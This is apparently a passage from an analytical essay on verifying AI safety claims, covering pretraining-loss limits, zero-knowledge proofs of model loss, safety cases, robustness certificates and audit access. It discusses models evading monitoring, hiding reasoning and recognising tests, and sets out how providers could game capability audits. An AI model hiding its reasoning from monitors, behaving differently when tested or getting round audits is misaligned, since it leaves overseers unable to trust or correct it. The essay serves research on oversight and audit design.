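A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had listed this weakness too, and OpenAI's curve shows how serious it was. thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The measure would have been a poor guide to progress in 2024 and is a better one in 2026, but it still measures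 only one source of capability.

Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would make the loss easy to manipulate. The third is that developers would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which faulty rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Some evidence suggests that more pre-training may even reduce misalignment. IT之家 reports that automated misalignment scores for recent Claude models fall as the pre-trained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates these results. The evidence is also limited to four models from one company.

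Kaplan concedes part of OpenAI's argument about monitoring. Stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. He still expects that developers can catch specific misbehaviour by making the monitoring models stronger too.

Instead of a single loss threshold, Kaplan wants a mixture of measures:

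- capability benchmarks on fully trained models
- direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor

The first two produce scores that a provider could prove. The rest depend on people having access to the company.

### Why two companies' losses are hard to compare

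According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI calculates its loss on a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of training. Anthropic uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

A common perplexity limit is difficult to set partly because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A common limit of 0.9 would catch the first model and miss the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve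 may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability, as Pachocki says in a footnote.

Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 17% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.40, but 55% if it is 0.65. A schedule of evenly spaced limits would therefore become more permissive near the floor, because each step would remove a larger share of the avoidable loss that remained.

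### Proving the loss of a secret model

A shared limit also requires companies to trust one another's figures. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But its own loss figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

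The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* could supply the missing evidence without revealing the weights. It follows the same order as the commit-sample-prove audit, but the auditor sets a range of acceptable losses instead of a maximum error rate. Once the provider has committed to its weights, the auditor picks a text S and the provider proves the model's total loss v on it. The relation is

R_loss = { ((c, S, v), w) : Commit(w) = c and −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; w) = v }

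where the sum runs over the tokens of S that the model has to predict. Anyone can divide v by the number of those tokens and take the exponential to get the perplexity. For a capability limit, the range would have only a lower end. A variant that proved only that v is above it would let a company keep the exact figure, which is commercially sensitive, to itself.

The provider commits to each model once, which takes about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that time keeps growing in proportion to model size, committing to a 400-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours. Proving the loss on 512 tokens takes an estimated 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest size tested, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

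An audit of 512 tokens would also be too short. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average over 512 independent tokens then has a standard error of 0.066, about the difference between OpenAI's 0.76 and the 0.70 at which it expects new abilities. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 90,000 tokens, or 176 proofs of that length. This would take about six and a half hours of computation for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is feasible. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real audit would need more tokens.

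The proof covers a fixed-point copy of the model, and rounding usually makes the copy's predictions slightly worse. This slightly hurts the provider on an ordinary test, but it helps the provider under a capability limit because the model looks less capable than it is. The auditor therefore has to set the fixed-point scale and allow for the rounding error.

### When a provider gains from a worse score

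A proof of a low loss shows that the committed model predicts the auditor's text at least that well, and a model can't do this by accident. A proof of a high loss is much weaker evidence of low capability, because a capable model can also predict badly. Even a sound proof guarantees only that v is the loss of these weights on this text, not that v is the lowest loss the provider could have achieved.

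Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the only two candidates for the next token. If someone flattens these to 0.75 and 0.25, the perplexity on the likelier token rises from 1.11 to 1.33. A user who always takes the likeliest token would notice nothing, because the top answer is the same. If the likelier token is correct nine times out of ten, the average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.398. That increase of 0.07 is again larger than the step from 0.76 to 0.70.

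In this example the flattening is the same as doubling the temperature, so it is easy to undo. An auditor can counter it by asking for the lowest loss over a range of temperatures, and by checking how often the top-ranked token is correct, which flattening does not change. A default FlashProve proof would not reveal the flattening, because it covers only the top-ranked token.

Further training can move the loss by much more, and its effect can't be undone by adjusting a setting. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier work in which developers adapted models to specialised text. The loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, but the loss on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. That rise is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's expected window, although the models and texts differ, and the developers weren't trying to raise the loss. To check for this, an auditor could briefly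 train a copy of the committed model on ordinary text, inside an enclave that hides the weights. If the loss drops much further than such a short run should achieve, the original figure was misleading.

A provider would gain from a model that had seen little of the kind of text the auditor measures, because its loss on that text would be higher. Training on the test items, the usual form of cheating, would lower the loss and hurt the provider. The auditor still needs to draw the text after the commitment, and should include several kinds, such as code, mathematics and ordinary prose, each with its own limit.

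A provider could also present a weaker model and keep a stronger one to itself. Proofs attached to each answer don't prevent this, because a limit on development has to cover models that have no customers. Anthropic's curve includes three such models, from August, September and November 2026. A commitment can't show that a company has no other model, so the auditor would need a full account of the company's chips and training runs. Getting that account involves all the difficulties of verifying compute.

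A false result would be harder to produce if the limit used several measures and reaching the threshold on any one of them triggered it. A capability index would have caught o3, which the loss missed. A company that wanted to avoid the limit would have to make its model look weak on every measure, and a model that really was that weak would be of little use to it. Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements besides perplexity, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give the loss.

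## Which provable statements bear on safety

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much weight to give one measurement. An auditor has to make the same judgement about every proved statement, and three questions help:

1. Which decision would change if the statement were false?
2. Which unproved premises connect the statement to safety?
3. How cheaply could a system satisfy the statement and still do the harm that worries the auditor?

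If no decision depends on a statement, nobody needs a proof of it. A provider could prove that its model has an even number of layers, but no regulator or customer would act differently if the number were odd. An auditor can use a proof's premises to identify what else to check.

Bayes' rule shows why it matters how hard a statement is for unsafe chatbots to satisfy. Suppose an auditor thinks a chatbot is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that 95% of safe chatbots would satisfy a given statement. If 90% of unsafe ones would too, a proof that the chatbot satisfies the statement raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to only 51%. If 10% of unsafe ones would, the probability rises to 90%.

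The table applies the questions to six kinds of statement.

| Statement | Decision if it were false | Main unproved premises | How a harmful system could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity: this reply came from the committed weights | Disregard the model's audit for this service | The audit was good, and the service uses the same settings and filters | At no cost, if the provider always serves the same harmful model |
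| Faithful execution: the committed model took the agreed test with these results | Reject the results | The test resembles real use, and the grader is right | At no cost, since a model that fails the test also satisfies the statement |
| Benchmark score: the committed model scored at least 98% | Withhold the certificate | The premises for faithful execution, and the model behaves the same outside tests | Cheaply if the provider knew the items, otherwise by pleasing the grader or recognising the test |
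| Compute total: training took less than 10²⁵ operations | Apply the rules for large models | The provider declared every run, and models below the limit are not dangerous | Fairly cheaply, if a larger model taught it |
| Architecture: the next token depends only on the weights and the visible text | Stop relying on monitors that read only the text | The text is honest and understandable, and the monitor works | At no cost, since ordinary language models already work this way |
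| Every input: an agent can't make a payment over $100 without a signed approval | Take away its access to the account | Every payment goes through the checked program, and the approver isn't deceived | By making many smaller payments |

The statements about identity and faithful execution are useful because they ensure that a test result is genuine and belongs to the right model. They don't separate safe models from unsafe ones, since harmful models can satisfy them just as easily.

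The payment limit prevents a harm instead of providing evidence about the agent's character. Even a malicious agent that satisfies it cannot make a large payment without approval. Because the agent may still be malicious, the auditor has to look for ways around the rule, and might add a limit on the daily total. Rules about single actions often have this weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

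### A safety case for the chatbot

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries combine such evidence in a safety case. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Someone therefore has to specify that use and how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company wants the chatbot with the 98% score to answer customers' questions, and can accept up to 5% of replies breaking its safety policy. (Rare but catastrophic failures would need a separate case.) After the provider committed to its weights, the auditor drew 1,000 prompts at random from recent customer conversations. A short safety case could read as follows.

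**Claim:** at most 5% of the chatbot's replies to customers will break the safety policy.

1. The committed model passed 980 of the 1,000 prompts. The cryptographic proof establishes this.
2. At most 2.9% of replies to prompts like these would fail the grader. This is the 95% upper bound for 20 failures in a random sample of 1,000.
3. At most 1% of the replies that the grader passes break the policy. People checked 300 of them at random and found no violations.
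4. At most 1% of future prompts will be of kinds missing from the sample. The company reviews its logs every month.
5. Customers use the system that took the test, with the same system prompt, filters and sampling settings. An attestation comes with each reply.
6. The chatbot doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. The prompts came from real conversations, so it had little to recognise.
7. The provider did not pick this result from several attempts. A public registry lists every attempt.

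Premises 2, 3 and 4 allow for 2.9%, 1% and 1% of unsafe replies, or 4.9% in total, just below the limit. If people had found one violation among the 300 replies, the bound in premise 3 would be about 1.6%, and the total would be 5.5%. The company would then have to check more replies or find a better grader before it could make the claim.

If premise 5, 6 or 7 is false, the calculation doesn't describe the service customers use. An auditor who is 95% sure of each of the six unproved premises can be only about 74% sure that all six are true if the premises are independent, and possibly as little as 70% sure if they aren't.

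A safety case also goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model. Zhao proposes updating the case automatically from machine-readable assertions. Each assertion contains a property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. It also contains a hash of the model so that nobody can reuse the assertion for a different version. A prototype blocked releases that broke a preset policy.

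Automation doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. In one of Zhao's examples, a question-answering system counts as "truthful" if its source data have a certificate and its search step meets a target for finding relevant documents. A system could find the right document, misreport what it says and still be labelled truthful.

The rules for combining assertions need the same care. Suppose two models resist attacks on 80% and 60% of inputs, and they vote together. They may fail on different inputs, so both may be right on as few as 80 + 60 − 100 = 40% of inputs. If a split vote can produce the wrong answer, the conservative figure for the pair is therefore 40%, lower than the 60% Zhao suggests it might be.

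### What a robustness certificate proves

The payment limit holds for every input because a small program enforces it. It is much harder to prove such statements about a neural network. The best-known examples are robustness certificates, which cover every input within a certain distance of a chosen one. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r, the certificate proves that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

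where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. A simple classifier shows how one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose it computes a score w·x + b and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If no entry of x changes by more than r, the score moves by at most r·Σ|wᵢ|. As long as |w·x + b| is larger than that, the answer stays the same. Verifiers can carry similar bounds through the layers of a neural network, but the bounds usually become looser with each layer.

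Randomised smoothing is a method that works for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, the answer can't change within a radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and p is above one half. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is about 1.16. The value of p comes from sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

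This neighbourhood is tiny. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three of them by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate covers a change spread evenly over the photograph only up to about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

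Certificates for text can cover word substitutions. If each of the 20 tokens in a prompt has five permitted substitutes, the certificate covers 6²⁰ prompts, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. Rephrasing a harmful request or translating it into another language probably produces a prompt that the certificate doesn't cover.

A robust answer can also be wrong. A filter that labels every prompt "harmless" never changes its answer, so its certificate has an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified. That share depends on which inputs are tested, so it has the same sampling problems as an ordinary accuracy score.

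Results from attack tests are weaker than certificates, although they can look similar. One of Zhao's sample assertions gives an image classifier a robustness of 0.85, meaning that it still classified 85% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks. A stronger attack might fool it more often, so the share of images that resist every permitted change is at most 85%. A certificate gives a lower bound on that share, whereas a proof that someone ran the attacks correctly would still give only an upper bound.

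### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Such a proof could have the form

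Pr_M(harm | system) ≤ ε

where M is the world model and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. But if the probabilities in M can be wrong by up to η, the real probability of harm may be as high as ε + η. With an ε of one in a million and a world model that may be off by one percentage point, the proof guarantees only that the risk is below about 1%.

One solution is an over-approximation, a world model that allows for everything that could really happen. A proof about it would also hold in reality. But the more possibilities the model includes, the harder it becomes to prove anything useful.

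In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which a team used an automated method to turn a neural network that had learned to add numbers into ordinary Python code. The team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen. Tegmark thinks such methods could go much further, and he wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they ban drugs that lack them.

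Some of what a network learns cannot be turned into readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety among its research areas, compares this with human knowledge. A physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers behind the Perseverance Mars lander proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so flawless software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

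Biology is even harder to model. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a piece of DNA can't harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The necessary measurements don't exist either. A map of one-millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would need over a million times as much storage.

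Supporters reply that Dickson attacks claims they don't make. One commenter on the post points out that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain known pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulation of the human body. It wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Another commenter, Agustin_Martinez_Suñe, rejects Dickson's suggestion that supporters expect a zero failure rate, because the safety specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

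Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raises two other objections. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools, and anyone who relies on a world model still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly, but supports formal verification as one method among several. The recent provers for models with hundreds of billions of parameters don't answer the objection about size, because they prove what a model did with one input, not what it would do with every possible input.

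The two sides are furthest apart on harms that involve human minds. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, suggests using the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A commenter on her post asks how anyone could build a reliable over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it. Another commenter thinks most of the plan is too immature to be useful soon, but expects AI to help make ordinary software more secure.

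Dickson doubted that advances in AI would come in time to help much, but they have since made proofs much easier to produce. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of other software. The team also found flaws that let Verus, a verification tool, accept false statements, so they had independent checkers confirm Verus's results. Specifications are now the weakest point, and AI agents write those too. The 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggest this is risky, because automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning.

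*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system, however fast, is limited in what it can certify, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can capture. The systems people want to build may still be within this limit, and engineers can design them to be easy to verify.

The critics are most convincing about harms that depend on biology or on how people react. Supporters have a stronger case for software, hardware and access controls, where engineers can write down exact rules. Chip designers already prove properties of their circuits, because they can define the inputs and states precisely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that even these proofs help only as far as the manufactured chip matches the design.

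Certificates for individual results are a more modest option. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes systems that produce a certificate with each result, so that people can check the result without trusting the system.

### Whether narrow claims support accountability

Claims much weaker than "this system is safe" can still help people hold AI developers to account. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argues that developers should make more claims that outsiders can check. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Few such claims can be proved mathematically.

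"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than an airline's advertising. Four of its ten recommendations concern institutions, including outside audits and rewards for finding flaws. According to the paper, verification would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a developer could confirm that its competitors follow the same practices.

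*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report on international agreements, concludes that within a few years states could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres if they made a serious effort. It reaches this conclusion despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

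The proposed system would work in three steps:

1. Secure chips or devices on the network produce commitments to the code, data and weights that a data centre uses.
2. The state sends the committed material to a neutral data centre that all sides have helped to build and inspect.
3. The neutral data centre runs the agreed checks and releases only the results.

Network devices might take only months to develop, but new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and states want to keep their use secret.

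A treaty can avoid part of the specification gap by adopting a rule that can be checked directly. If states agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a proof that a declared run stayed below the limit is direct evidence that it complied. States would still need satellites, intelligence and inspections to look for undeclared data centres. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the limit makes anyone safer, and they may be tempted to choose a rule because it is easy to check.

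*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) is more sceptical of technical verification. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into a computation, and the paper argues that the field shares unexamined assumptions. It also argues that existing approaches contain systematic fallacies that dishonest companies can exploit, so people trust the process too much. It calls for verification to draw on other disciplines and include non-technical methods.

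The attack by Luck and colleagues fits this criticism, because it exploited an assumption about the audit data. But the repair, a change in the order of events, was also technical. A better protocol can close some loopholes, but people have to decide how to fix others, such as a poor definition of fairness.

Brundage and colleagues' argument largely withstands the criticism because it doesn't rely on cryptography alone. They acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified and that governments and standards bodies have to give developers the right incentives. Harack and colleagues' system is more vulnerable to it because the system depends on good tests inside the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues recommend research on "meta-evaluations", which check that a secret test does what its designers claim, but accept that these may never be perfect.

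A signed claim can be useful even if it later turns out to be false. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) distinguishes a record's integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which outsiders have to check. Suppose a provider signs a statement that it registered all its tests, and an employee later reveals five unregistered ones. The signature prevents the provider from denying that it made the claim.

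The forum post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* goes further and treats a refusal to be verified as evidence of wrongdoing. Its main example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which did not adopt a method that lets customers check that their balances are included in an exchange's accounts. FTX collapsed in 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars in customer deposits.

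A refusal is stronger evidence of dishonesty when honest providers rarely refuse. Suppose 20% of providers are dishonest and 90% of those would refuse. If 60% of honest providers would also refuse because of the cost, a refusal raises the probability of dishonesty only from 20% to 27%. If only 5% of honest providers would refuse, it rises to 82%. An honest provider has a good reason to refuse to prove every reply if doing so would multiply its computing costs by more than 70, but less reason to refuse a single audit that protects its secrets.

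The post recommends zero-knowledge proofs when there is little secret data, an algorithm can interpret it, and the auditor already knows it is authentic. In many AI audits, establishing that the data is authentic is the difficult part.

### What auditors can find inside a model

A proof establishes a statement that someone has already specified. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to look for problems nobody has anticipated, and that queries alone are a poor way to find them.

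| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own queries | Test sets and attacks based on replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms and searches for hidden abilities |
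| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | The same methods, with less risk of a leak |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing faults to their causes and finding gaps in earlier tests |

Fine-tuning can show that a model still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures. An auditor who sees only a high refusal rate would miss this risk, which matters especially if outsiders can fine-tune the model.

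A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that, according to its designers, can use proofs to emulate white-box access while keeping the model and data hidden. Auditors specify their questions, and the provider proves the answers. The designers had not yet scaled the system beyond logistic regression, a very simple kind of model.

Faster provers may remove that limit, but they won't help an auditor who doesn't know what to ask. An auditor with white-box access can notice something odd, try a new attack and use the result to choose the next step. A provider could prove the outcome of each step, but only after the auditor had thought of that step.

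Claims verified with access to a model's internals also have a specification gap. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) suggests that by 2028 a provider could give EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit in secure hardware. The certificate would include how accurately a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) detects a given property. But detecting a problem does not by itself prevent it. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what a model represented internally and how well its outputs could be corrected, and argues that understanding a model may not translate into action.

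White-box auditors also need proof that the weights they examine are the ones customers use. Even full access to the weights can't show this without a commitment linking the audited weights to the deployed ones. An enclave could let auditors run their own attacks on the committed weights without copying them, and could sign a record of anything they find.

An attested record of a failure would need far fewer premises than a safety certificate. A single attested reply with instructions for making a weapon is enough to show that the model can produce them. People still have to confirm that the instructions are dangerous and that the service uses the same weights and safeguards, but they don't need a random sample or an estimate of how often the failure occurs.
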